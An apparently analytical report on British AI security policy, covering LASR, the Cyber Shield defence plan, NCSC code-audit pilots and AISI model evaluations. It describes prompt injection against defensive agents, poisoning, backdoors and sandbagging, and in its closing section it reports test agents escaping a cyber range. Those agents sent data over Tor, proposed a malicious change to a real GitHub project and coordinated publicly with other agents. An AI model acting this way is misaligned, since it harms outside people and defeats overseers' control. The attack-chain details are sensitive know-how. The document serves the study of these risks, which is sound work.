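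The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, said it would study vulnerabilities in AI models, look for ways to detect interference with them, and build safeguards against malicious use. Its Defence and National Security Grand Challenge, the part of the institute that works with the government on defence, is to commission research from other universities in Britain and allied countries. That team had published a call for AI security research in August 2024, three months before LASR's launch. The call shows the kind of question that interested the Turing, though not what LASR has funded.

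Some of the questions were very theoretical. Innovate UK's *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security Call for Proposals 2024* (2024) asked whether a tool called the neural tangent kernel could reveal anything about a model's security while it was still being trained. Training changes a model's weights in small steps that reduce its errors, and mathematicians call the smooth version of this path a gradient flow. The kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's answer to another. To calculate it for two inputs, x and x′, you take the gradient of the model's output at each one (a list of how sensitive the output is to every weight), multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the results:

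K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

If K is large, training on x′ strongly affects the answer to x. In extremely wide networks, K hardly changes during training, so researchers can predict roughly what the model will learn.

This could help against data poisoning. If an attacker slipped a poisoned email into the broadband company's training archive, the kernel between that email and a genuine customer's email would estimate how much the poison affects the assistant's answer to the customer. In its call, the Turing asked whether some regions of the training path are more secure than others, and whether developers could detect these regions or steer towards them. But real models aren't infinitely wide, and their K changes as they learn, so a theorem about the idealised network may not hold for the one in use.

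The call also covered model inversion, in which an attacker works backwards from a model's output to inputs that could have produced it. For example, an attacker might start with a person's name and reconstruct the face that a recognition system matches to it. The Turing asked whether anyone could guarantee that a model resists such attacks.

Queen's University Belfast takes part through its Centre for Secure Information Technologies (CSIT), which already did research combining AI and cyber security. Paul Miller, its deputy director, gave the examples of making AI-based malware detectors harder to fool and formally verifying the AI models in self-driving vehicles. Attackers can fool malware detectors by altering a malicious program, without changing what it does, until the detector classes it as harmless.

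Formal verification means proving something about a system instead of testing samples. For software that reads road signs, an engineer might try to prove that it will still recognise a particular stop sign if every pixel gets up to 2% brighter or darker. There are far too many altered pictures to test one by one, but the engineer can follow the whole range of possible pixel values through the network and calculate the range of possible outputs. If "stop" beats every other answer throughout that range, the proof is complete. Even a very long run of successful tests leaves room for a small failure rate, and a proof does not. But proofs take much more computation as networks grow, and somebody has to write down exactly what the system must do. It is much harder to define every email that might mislead a helpdesk assistant than a 2% change in brightness.

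Plexal's job is to bring in companies. It calls itself the "front door for industry" and runs a shared workspace, the LASR Hub, at its offices in Stratford, east London. It also ran an online community, LASR Connect, which its *LASR Programme Portal* now lists as archived. Most of LASR's visible activity so far has been Plexal's work with small firms.

### The programmes for small firms

The first programme was LASR Validate. LASR (2024) posted the call for applications on 30 December 2024, with a deadline of 25 February 2025. Plexal's *LASR Validate begins* describes a six-week programme in which small British firms learned about security problems in finance, telecoms, defence and national security, worked with each other, and could propose a proof of concept. A proof of concept is a small demonstration that an idea works, done before anyone spends money on a full product.

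Plexal chose six firms, three of which had products that clearly address risks in using AI. eCora sells a container that hides a program from users and hackers while it runs on someone else's computer, which could make a model harder to steal. Fendr's founders had seen sensitive code leak into a language model, so they built software that monitors for such leaks. Syncrosis says its platform detects and neutralises poisoned queries and prompt injections.

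The other three worked less directly on AI security. Aeris-UK simulates complex systems, such as battlefields and infrastructure, to find their weak points. Fuzzy Labs makes open-source tools that help companies deploy AI models. Pytilia tries to reduce false alarms from AI models by learning from human analysts' corrections.

Syncrosis's defence against prompt injection is hard to judge until an adaptive attacker has tried to break it. The six-week programme, which brought firms together with researchers and government officials, was a good opportunity to run that test and publish the score. If anyone did this, LASR hasn't reported it. LASR says that the firms tested their assumptions, strengthened their propositions and built relationships, and that the lessons informed later programmes. It reports no proof of concept, contract or investment.

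Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, backed LASR's second programme. It became LASR's first technology partner in May 2025, at the NCSC's CyberUK conference. Cisco's *Building Trustworthy AI* offered the start-ups funding, mentoring, a secure testbed and space at the Stratford hub, and called for applications by 9 July 2025. LASR (2025), which posted the call on 1 July, gives the deadline as 15 September. The organisers may have extended it.

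The programme was about AI agents and covered three areas. To illustrate them, suppose the broadband company replaces its helpdesk assistant with several agents, one of which books engineers' visits by exchanging messages with a contractor's agent.

The company's agent first has to find the contractor's agent and check that it is genuine. When you visit a website, your browser looks up the address in the domain name system (DNS) and uses an encrypted protocol, HTTPS, to check that it has reached the right site. Agents have no equivalent that everybody uses. LASR wanted start-ups to build the "DNS and HTTPS of agents", so that a criminal's agent couldn't pose as the contractor's and collect customers' addresses.

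The agents also need company data, which they often get through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the company's documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. An attacker who can edit one of those documents can mislead the agent, and a badly configured search may return files that the customer has no right to see. LASR asked for ways to check what agents retrieve, and to process the data with "confidential computing". This uses special hardware to protect data while a program is using it, even from the computer's owner, but it does not protect the agent from documents that were already false when it retrieved them.

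LASR's remaining area was the infrastructure that supports the agents: the shared memory, the login systems, the software that assigns tasks, and the process for releasing new versions. An attacker who got into the shared memory could plant a false note, such as "this customer has already proved her identity", and every agent that read it might act on it. LASR said this area did not cover the behaviour of the agents themselves.

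These were well-chosen problems. LASR posted the call ten months before the NCSC and its allies published their joint guidance on agents, which warns about some of the same weaknesses. Ordinary engineering can also make progress on several of the problems before language models themselves are fixed. But Cisco's influence is easy to see. LASR's description of the agent directory drew on Cisco's "Internet of Agents" initiative, and a company that sells networks would naturally like agents to connect over secure ones. This isn't a scandal, but it suggests that sponsors shape the research agenda when the state relies on them for money. LASR's page on the programme doesn't name the firms that took part or describe what they built.

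Cisco also sponsored the third programme, announced on 1 December 2025 in LASR's *Plexal and Cisco call on UK SMEs to secure AI supply chain* (2025). An AI supply chain is everything that goes into a system from outside, including models, data, software and hardware. In *Securing the age of AI*, Kate of the NCSC told Powell that these chains are harder to track than ordinary software supply chains because data directly affects how the system behaves, and that there is no global consensus on how to record where the parts came from.

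Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* names three firms that Plexal chose in 2026. Tikos Technologies traces which parts of a model's network are active when it produces an answer, to look for vulnerabilities and possible misuse. This is a useful way to look for a backdoor, which may show no outward sign until someone triggers it. Secure Agentics monitors agents while they work and steps in if they start to misbehave, which could catch a compromised component that got through earlier checks. Mind Foundry, which grew out of Oxford University, turns sensor data into information for defence and security customers, but Plexal's description doesn't explain how this would secure a supply chain.

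Most recent attacks on AI supply chains were ordinary software compromises, so it is fair to object that these firms are preparing for the wrong attacks. But research exists partly to prepare for attacks that aren't common yet. The small number of known backdoors isn't very reassuring, because anyone who has planted a good one in a popular model has every reason to keep quiet about it. Plexal's announcement came at the start of the programme and gives no results.

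### Papers and research questions

LASR's research results are hard to find. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* lists three subjects (supply chains, agents and infrastructure) but no papers. LASR's home page has a heading for its latest findings with nothing under it. Searches of the main preprint server for computer science find no paper that credits the laboratory.

Such papers may still exist. Researchers often thank their funders at the end of a paper, where a search can miss it. LASR's website is also unfinished, with placeholder text where the doctoral vacancies should be, so the people who run it may not have listed the papers. LASR researchers showed their projects in public at least once, at side events of a conference that the GCSCC held in Oxford from 29 September to 1 October 2025.

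The research may also be too new to judge. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2025 would normally finish in 2028 or 2029. But machine learning researchers often publish several papers before they finish a thesis, so it is reasonable to expect a few by the end of 2026.

Some of the laboratory's work may never be published. The University of Oxford's *LASR Operations Manager* (2025), a job advertisement from that December, required security clearance, including "developed vetting", the level for people with regular access to the most sensitive secrets. An administrator who handles contracts and reports to the funder might need this clearance even if the students do not, but it is an unusual requirement for a university office job.

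The NCSC also encourages outsiders to work on its problems by publishing a research problem book, a collection of questions it would like researchers to tackle. In October 2026 it announced a new chapter on AI, describing a "revolution" where AI meets cyber security. A problem book costs very little and anyone can use it, but it comes with no funding for answering the questions, which LASR can provide.

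The centre's own AI researchers have a broader remit than LASR's. According to 2B Security Forum's *Jessica Knight* (2026), a short biography of one of them, the team works on the security of AI, AI for security and AI-enabled threats. LASR's published topics all concern the security of AI. Knight, a mathematician, is particularly interested in formal guarantees of model security, the same idea as the verification work in Belfast.

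The NCSC has good reason to want guarantees. Kate told Powell that test environments always differ from real use, and that nobody can realistically test an AI system for every weakness. A proof would avoid that problem where one is possible. Nobody has a proof for large language models that covers the attacks people worry about, and companies with quarterly targets will rarely pay for such slow, uncertain research. This makes it a good candidate for LASR if the laboratory is to do work that companies won't.

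### Has the private money followed?

The founders said that £8.22 million of public money would be catalytic, drawing in substantial investment from industry. This claim is more precise than most of what they said, and it could be checked if we knew how much private money arrived and how much of it companies would have spent anyway. LASR's announcements don't give the first figure, and without it nobody can estimate the second.

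The one named corporate sponsor is Cisco, which has supported two programmes and promised start-ups access to funding. Neither its announcement nor LASR's gives a sum. The two programmes with published lists of participants had nine firms between them. If each had received £100,000, an illustrative figure, the total would be £900,000, about a ninth of the government's grant. Even a generous start-up programme would therefore not be nearly enough to make the private contribution larger than the public one. Bigger sums would have to come from elsewhere, such as investors who later buy shares in the firms, or companies that pay for research at the universities. LASR hasn't published evidence of either.

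The pattern fits the prediction that companies would pay for products. Cisco's money went to start-ups working on agents and supply chains, where Cisco might buy the results or sell alongside them. The announcements don't show any company paying for the doctoral students or the mathematics.

The government's own later contributions are also unclear. The government was still sponsoring LASR's supply chain programme in 2026, and Oxford advertised the operations job as an open-ended, grant-funded post, so LASR continued beyond its first year. But the announcements don't specify whether the money came from the original £8.22 million or a new award.

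DSIT has published such figures for a neighbouring project, the Cyber-AI Hub. Queen's University Belfast also runs this separate government programme, whose work includes supporting joint projects between the university and local cyber security companies. DSIT's *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* (2025) reports contributions of £2.2 million from industry and £2.3 million from the university. DSIT hired outside evaluators in November 2023, near the start of the 2023 to 2027 programme, to follow it as it progressed. The figures let taxpayers see how much companies contributed, but not what they would have spent without the hub.

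LASR is younger, and it can't publish everything because its partners include intelligence agencies. But it could probably publish the total that companies have contributed. It already names Cisco as a sponsor and names most of the firms it has helped, and an annual figure for private investment would be of little use to a hostile state.

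## Cyber Shield: the case for AI defence run by the state

The 2023 guidelines leave defence to companies, and LASR funds research that may make it easier in a few years. In 2026 GCHQ and the NCSC argued that Britain also needed faster defences. If an attacker's AI agents can find a flaw and break in within minutes, a written warning that a hospital's IT staff read the following week is not much use. The two agencies therefore want the state to help build AI agents that defend networks at the same speed, in a programme called Cyber Shield.

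### From a lecture to a budget

Dan Jarvis, the security minister, outlined the idea in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, discussed it on 27 May in a lecture at Bletchley Park. The Indian news site ThePrint published the full text as *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). She said that GCHQ's experts were producing "unprecedented levels of advice and guidance", but that businesses had to act immediately. GCHQ had also drawn up a blueprint for building AI agents into national cyber defence, though she gave few details, as The Stack noted in *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense*. Computer Weekly reported the target date in *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*.

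The NCSC published the plan on 7 July and justified it mostly by the growing speed of attacks. According to Muncaster, the NCSC thinks AI has cut some of an attacker's work, such as identifying a target's software and searching it for flaws, from weeks to minutes. The NCSC also admitted that many organisations still don't follow the good practice in its Cyber Assessment Framework, which suggests that advice hasn't been enough even against slower attacks. But the case for Cyber Shield rests partly on a forecast, because the NCSC had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real system, from first entry to final damage, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026).

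One reason for the state to run AI defence, even though companies already sell security software, is that a single hospital can't see that the same intruder tried forty others last night. Another is that a hospital's warning mostly helps others, so nobody has much reason to pay for sharing it. The state wouldn't run everything, though. The NCSC wants each organisation to keep control of the agents on its own network, and Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, wrote that neither the NCSC nor the government could build the system alone, Computer Weekly reported. The NCSC invited universities, infrastructure operators, security firms and frontier AI developers to join, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

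In October, HM Treasury announced £60 million for Cyber Shield in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). A challenge fund for British firms takes £25 million, leaving £35 million for everything else, including early work on a "regulatory sandbox" where companies could try out defensive agents under supervision. A separate £70 million will set up a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre to search infrastructure and the wider economy for flaws. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) noted that the Treasury didn't say when the tools would be in use or how far they could act without human involvement.

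In November the NCSC gave Cyber Shield its own chapter in the annual review. The chapter's title calls it an "ecosystem", which fits the July plan for many partners better than a single government system would. The NCSC still advises organisations too. In NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), a press release from the same month, it blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving them exposed and called on them to invest urgently.

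### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The NCSC listed six capabilities that Cyber Shield needs. AI agents would do much of the work. "Red" agents would act as friendly attackers and look for ways in, while "blue" agents would watch for intruders and respond to them.

Suppose a hospital set up a server years ago so that staff could log in from home, and then forgot about it. The server runs old software with a known flaw. The first capability, *national-level scanning*, would find the server by automatically checking the internet addresses of critical organisations for exposed weaknesses.

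*Vulnerability discovery and mitigation* would come next. A red agent working for the hospital would test whether an attacker could reach other systems from the server. It might find that the server shares a password with the system that stores X-rays, which would make the flaw urgent. A blue agent would fetch the security update, test it on a copy of the server, and ask an engineer for permission to install it. The red agent would then repeat the attack to check that the repair worked.

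The hospital also needs to know whether somebody got in first. Under *coordinated detection and response*, the blue agent would search the server's logs, find a login from an unfamiliar address at three in the morning, and cut the server off from the network. It would also warn other hospitals, whose agents would look for the same address in their own logs. This requires *federated agents*, which belong to different organisations but can identify and trust one another. The hospital's agent must be able to tell a real warning from a fake one that an attacker sent to make it shut something down.

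*National-level mitigation* could then block the intruder's address or website across the country. All of this depends on the remaining capability, *reliable and explainable AI*, because the engineer has to know why the agent proposes to change a hospital system and be able to trust it to act while she is asleep.

The pieces are at very different stages:

| Capability | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|
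| National-level scanning | The NCSC already scans British networks in some form |
| Vulnerability discovery and mitigation | Pilots have found flaws in government code, but fully autonomous repair doesn't exist |
| Coordinated detection and response | The NCSC's Early Warning service alerts organisations that sign up; shared AI agents are only a plan |
| Federated agents | Planned |
| National-level mitigation | The NCSC already blocks known malicious websites for public bodies; the plan would widen and automate this |
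| Reliable and explainable AI | Still a research problem |

According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC acknowledged that some of Cyber Shield's functions need significant research progress. DSIT launched Cyber Shield with the NCSC fifteen days before the government broke up the department. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes DSIT's merger into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

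### What defenders can already do

The NCSC and AISI made the more general case for defensive AI in a joint blog post. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* summarises the three uses they proposed: hardening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intruders, and automating the response. They wanted organisations to prepare now so that defenders keep an advantage as models improve.

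Defenders have some advantages. They own the source code, so they can search it with the best available model before an attacker does, and fix what they find. But NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says in its subtitle that "Defenders can’t use AI in the same way attackers can". One obvious reason is that an attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another one, while a hospital whose own agent crashes a server may have to cancel operations.

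The public evidence is strongest for hardening, and most of it comes from a pilot described in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The centre, set up by the NCSC and DSIT, ran weekly sessions for a month in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search their code for weaknesses, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists. The teams made 407 findings, including critical flaws that could let an outsider get past a login, read data or run programs on a government machine. The departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses.

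One of the worst flaws was in the code behind a key government digital service. The team kept the code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, and had set up automatic jobs there. GitHub normally applies extra checks when a stranger proposes a change to the code, but they didn't apply to one job because a comment could start it. The job copied part of the comment into a command, which is much the same mistake as SQL injection. A stranger could therefore write a comment that ran code on the machine doing the job, and possibly steal the keys stored there.

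The teams checked the models' findings. One passed each piece of code through six AI stages, each challenging the findings of the previous stage, and a person then checked every line of the result. Another ran ordinary scanning programs first, then used the models to work out whether several small weaknesses could combine into a serious one. The coordination centre concluded that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model. It mentioned Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as examples of recent progress but didn't list the models the teams used. At least one department must have used Anthropic's, because it built five "Claude Skills", which are reusable sets of instructions for that company's models.

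The models' usage fees came to £13,000, or about £32 per finding. That leaves out the wages of the people who ran the sessions, checked the results and made the repairs, which were probably much higher.

The government's larger figure of over a thousand potential vulnerabilities from two pilots is harder to interpret. The Cabinet Office dropped the word "potential" from the summary at the top of its press release. It linked only to the account of the first pilot, so there is no comparable public description of where the other 600 or so came from. The second pilot may be the second phase that the coordination centre had planned, with more departments, more models and code that isn't public. According to Stan, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. If he meant the same pilots, about half the findings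 were new.

Some of the first 407 flaws were not new, and departments had already protected themselves against some of those in other ways. The teams patched the critical and high-risk flaws that they thought an attacker could use, rather than every flaw on the list. The count also leaves out any flaws the models missed, so a department that fixes fifty may have five left or five hundred. The government could estimate how many the models miss by planting flaws in a copy of the code and counting how many they find.

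Even so, the result is impressive for one month's work, and it fits other reports. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) quotes Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, as saying in June that models were finding flaws in government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to uncover. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's staff used frontier models to test their own research platform.

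### Repairs that break things

A security agent that changes the wrong setting can harm a hospital as much as an intruder can. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and many English GP surgeries lost access to patient records. The failure involved no attacker and no AI, but CrowdStrike's software could change millions of machines at once, and automated repair on a national scale would need similar power.

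According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the NCSC plans for its agents to find problems first and repair them later, and system owners will decide what an agent may change. This is sensible, but requiring an engineer to approve every repair would bring back the delay that Cyber Shield is supposed to remove. Sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them would help. An agent could disconnect a laptop by itself, since a person can reconnect it in a minute, but new software for an infusion pump could wait until an engineer approves it in the morning.

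The NCSC's own advice about agents is harder to reconcile with the plan. The joint guidance from May advises keeping agents to low-risk tasks, and defending a hospital network is not one. It also warns, in Osborne Clarke's summary, that agents can interpret instructions in unexpected ways and that their errors may be hard to trace. The NCSC could reply that the advice is about the agents of 2026 and that it wants reliable AI before it gives agents these powers, which would mean waiting for the research.

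Prompt injection makes the problem worse. A blue agent reads text that attackers may have written, including emails, file names and logs. An intruder could leave a line in a log telling the agent that the strange traffic is an authorised test. Under David C's rule, a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so the agent could investigate but not act. One way round this is for the agent to fill in a short form and for ordinary code to decide whether the answers justify disconnecting a machine. An attacker could still fool the agent, but could not get it to do anything the code doesn't allow.

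### Dependence on foreign models

The NCSC calls Cyber Shield a "sovereign" capability, but the models named in the pilot are American. An American supplier could raise its prices, restrict access or obey an order from its own government to stop serving Britain. It might also see the code that departments send for checking, and private code could reveal where the government's systems are weak. The first pilot mostly avoided this problem because the code was already public.

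Ministers share some of the worry. Narayan said in October that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Keast-Butler was more relaxed in her lecture, saying that sovereignty doesn't have to mean "made in the UK" as long as the country manages its suppliers, dependencies and data carefully.

The evidence mostly favours her. If the design of the process matters more than the model, departments can change suppliers without starting again. The AI Security Institute also found that the best downloadable model was only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The government could keep a copy of such a model, and no supplier could take it away. But that model, GLM-5.2, is Chinese, and a backdoor in software that defends British hospitals would be a serious problem. The money for British firms won't remove the dependence soon. The challenge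 fund and the *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, which has an NCSC challenge on testing agents, are far more likely to pay for tools built around models than for a British frontier model.

### Whether five years is too long

Keast-Butler's five-year timetable for the shield ends in 2031. In November the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so they could arrive more than two years before the shield is finished. The NCSC could fairly reply that scanning and code searches are useful now. Meanwhile, it still relies on advice. On 1 December, after two AI models had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network, it told organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

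Some critics think the advice matters more than the shield. Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse told SecurityWeek that most victims are breached because they fail at basics such as patching and access control, not because of sophisticated AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) adds that fast automated attacks are not new. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which badly disrupted the NHS, spread by itself to somewhere between 3 and 16 million computers. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before, so hospitals could have protected themselves without AI by installing it.

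WannaCry is only a partial guide, because it relied on one flaw that everybody could fix in advance, and AI agents are getting better at finding flaws that nobody knows about. But the critics are right that the delays come after flaws are found. The pilot teams found that agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and every real one still had to go through a department's normal patching. Nearly a third of government IT is outdated, according to a critic quoted in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026), and some old systems no longer get updates at all. The NERV Centre will add to the backlog of unfixed flaws unless somebody also pays for repairs. Engineers to install fixes and money to replace old systems would probably do more good than autonomous agents against the attacks that the NCSC expects by 2028.

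## The AI Security Institute: testing the models, and how technical reach compares

How soon Britain needs automated defences depends on how well AI models can attack a network. The NCSC forecasts this ability, and AISI tests it in experiments. AISI's staff get the newest models, often before the public does, and set them tasks such as breaking into a simulated company.

### Why a government would test models itself

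The government's basic argument for the institute, made in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was that governments couldn't regulate AI well without understanding it better than they did then. It also didn't want Britain to be caught off guard by progress in such an uncertain field.

Officials could instead read what companies publish about tests of their own models, but the companies choose those tests and want to sell the product. In October 2024 the institute argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside testers can check companies' claims without that conflict of interest, and may find weaknesses that a company's own staff miss.

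A state body can also use secret information. A developer can check whether its model answers questions about making a nerve agent, but it probably doesn't know which step has been stopping real terrorists, where a model's help would matter most. The security services may know. This is the best argument for having a government do the testing rather than a non-profit such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do and doesn't sell AI models either.

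The case for testing before release is mostly practical. If testers find a way round a model's safeguards a week before launch, the developer can fix it before any criminal has the model. After launch, criminals may exploit the flaw before the developer fixes it. If the model is open, a fix comes too late, because people who have downloaded the model can keep the flawed version.

AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a model as safe. Still, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. That count would be more useful if we knew how serious the vulnerabilities were and how many the developers would have found themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

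### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next month and has agreed to let AISI test how much the model would help someone break into computer networks.

The institute first has to decide whether a model is worth testing. In its first year it concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best available. One sign is the amount of computing power used in training, since more of it tends to produce a more capable model. AISI admits that this could miss dangerous models, such as a small one trained only on biological data.

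The testers then work out who might misuse the model and how. If they are worried about beginners, they should write prompts as a beginner would, and AISI suggests copying them from recordings of beginners using AI. If they are worried about a foreign intelligence agency, they should get as much out of the model as they can. They would also like to decide in advance which results would be alarming, because it is easy to explain away a bad score afterwards. In 2024 AISI was still working towards such thresholds.

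The cheapest tests are automatic. The model answers a long list of questions, and another model marks the answers using a guide written by experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a job to do on a computer. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. The slowest tests are uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as an internet search. These studies come closest to measuring how much danger the model adds, since a model that recites facts anyone could look up doesn't add much.

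Launch dates rarely leave time for every test, so AISI sorted its tests into tiers. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and the report. A worrying result leads to another week or two of tests that need more human work. A very worrying one leads to several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. Testing a model that went through every tier could take well over a month, and a company racing its competitors may not want to wait that long. AISI described these tiers as its ideal, so real evaluations may well have fallen short of them.

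Much of the skill in testing lies in getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers rewrite their instructions, connect the model to software tools and sometimes train it further on the subject. Developers usually add filters that block dangerous requests, but AISI can have these switched off. Testers tune their methods on practice tasks and then measure the model on different ones, so that the tuning doesn't inflate the results.

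A score of 60% means little by itself, so AISI gives the same tests to other models or to people for comparison. It then reports its findings to the developer, which may strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or go ahead without changes. AISI can't overrule that decision.

A success in these tests shows that a model can break into the simulated network, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing time. AISI said in 2024 that it was still a long way from drawing out all the capabilities that a determined attacker could. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published an assessment of ten ways to detect it.

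### The 2026 cyber tests

For a long time AISI's main hacking test was the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the model must find a hidden "flag" on a target computer. No model could finish the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, but a real break-in needs many skills in a row. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also criticised the puzzles for poorly representing the monitoring that defenders use. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring attack skills.

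On the range The Last Ones, a model has to take over a small company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished a range, which suggested that progress was not limited to one company, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

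In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had beaten Cooling Tower, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

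| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
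| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing The Last Ones on each attempt, a gap of three or more successes would turn up in about a quarter of comparisons. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress than the rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones.

These networks were also easy targets because no defenders were watching and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it promised harder ranges.

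AISI built the networks in consultation with the NCSC, and on 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. It has separate sections for ordinary office work, network management and research. Each section is an Active Directory "forest", a self-contained system of Windows accounts and permissions, so controlling one doesn't automatically give control of the next. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, keeps a special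 computer for administrators and runs protective software on its machines.

Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but without an account. Its goal, given without hints, was to obtain the password hash of the research section's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled version of a password, and an attacker can often log in with a Windows hash without unscrambling it. The models worked out how the protected services behaved, tested their ideas and wrote or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour to the same degree on its earlier ranges.

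GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) presumably took its five-hour figure from the fastest run. Twelve successes out of 12 is much stronger evidence than three out of ten. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

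The result still has several weaknesses. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so members of the public using either model would face filters that the testers didn't. Nobody was defending the network, though protective software was running. AISI also turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company.

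The most awkward problem was a mistake in a router that let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the company. They reached the protected internal machines without first breaking into the ones facing the internet, so the tests don't show that the models could have got in from outside. But real networks contain similar mistakes, and an attacker who has tricked one employee often starts inside the network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the router mistake can't have been enough on its own.

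The safeguards matter less over time, because downloadable models catch up and their users can remove the filters. AISI found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the smaller gap holds for attacks as hard as this one, anyone could download a model about as good as GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027.

The NCSC responded on the same day. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. This roughly matches the government's case for AISI, in which one body measures something new and another tells thousands of organisations what to do about it.

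### The test agents that attacked real people

Cyber ranges are supposed to keep the attacks inside the simulation. In July 2026 some of the attacks got out.

AISI ran 122 tests with seven models to compare an old range with a new one, and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff read the agent's logs and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub.

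AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in about one run in five, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

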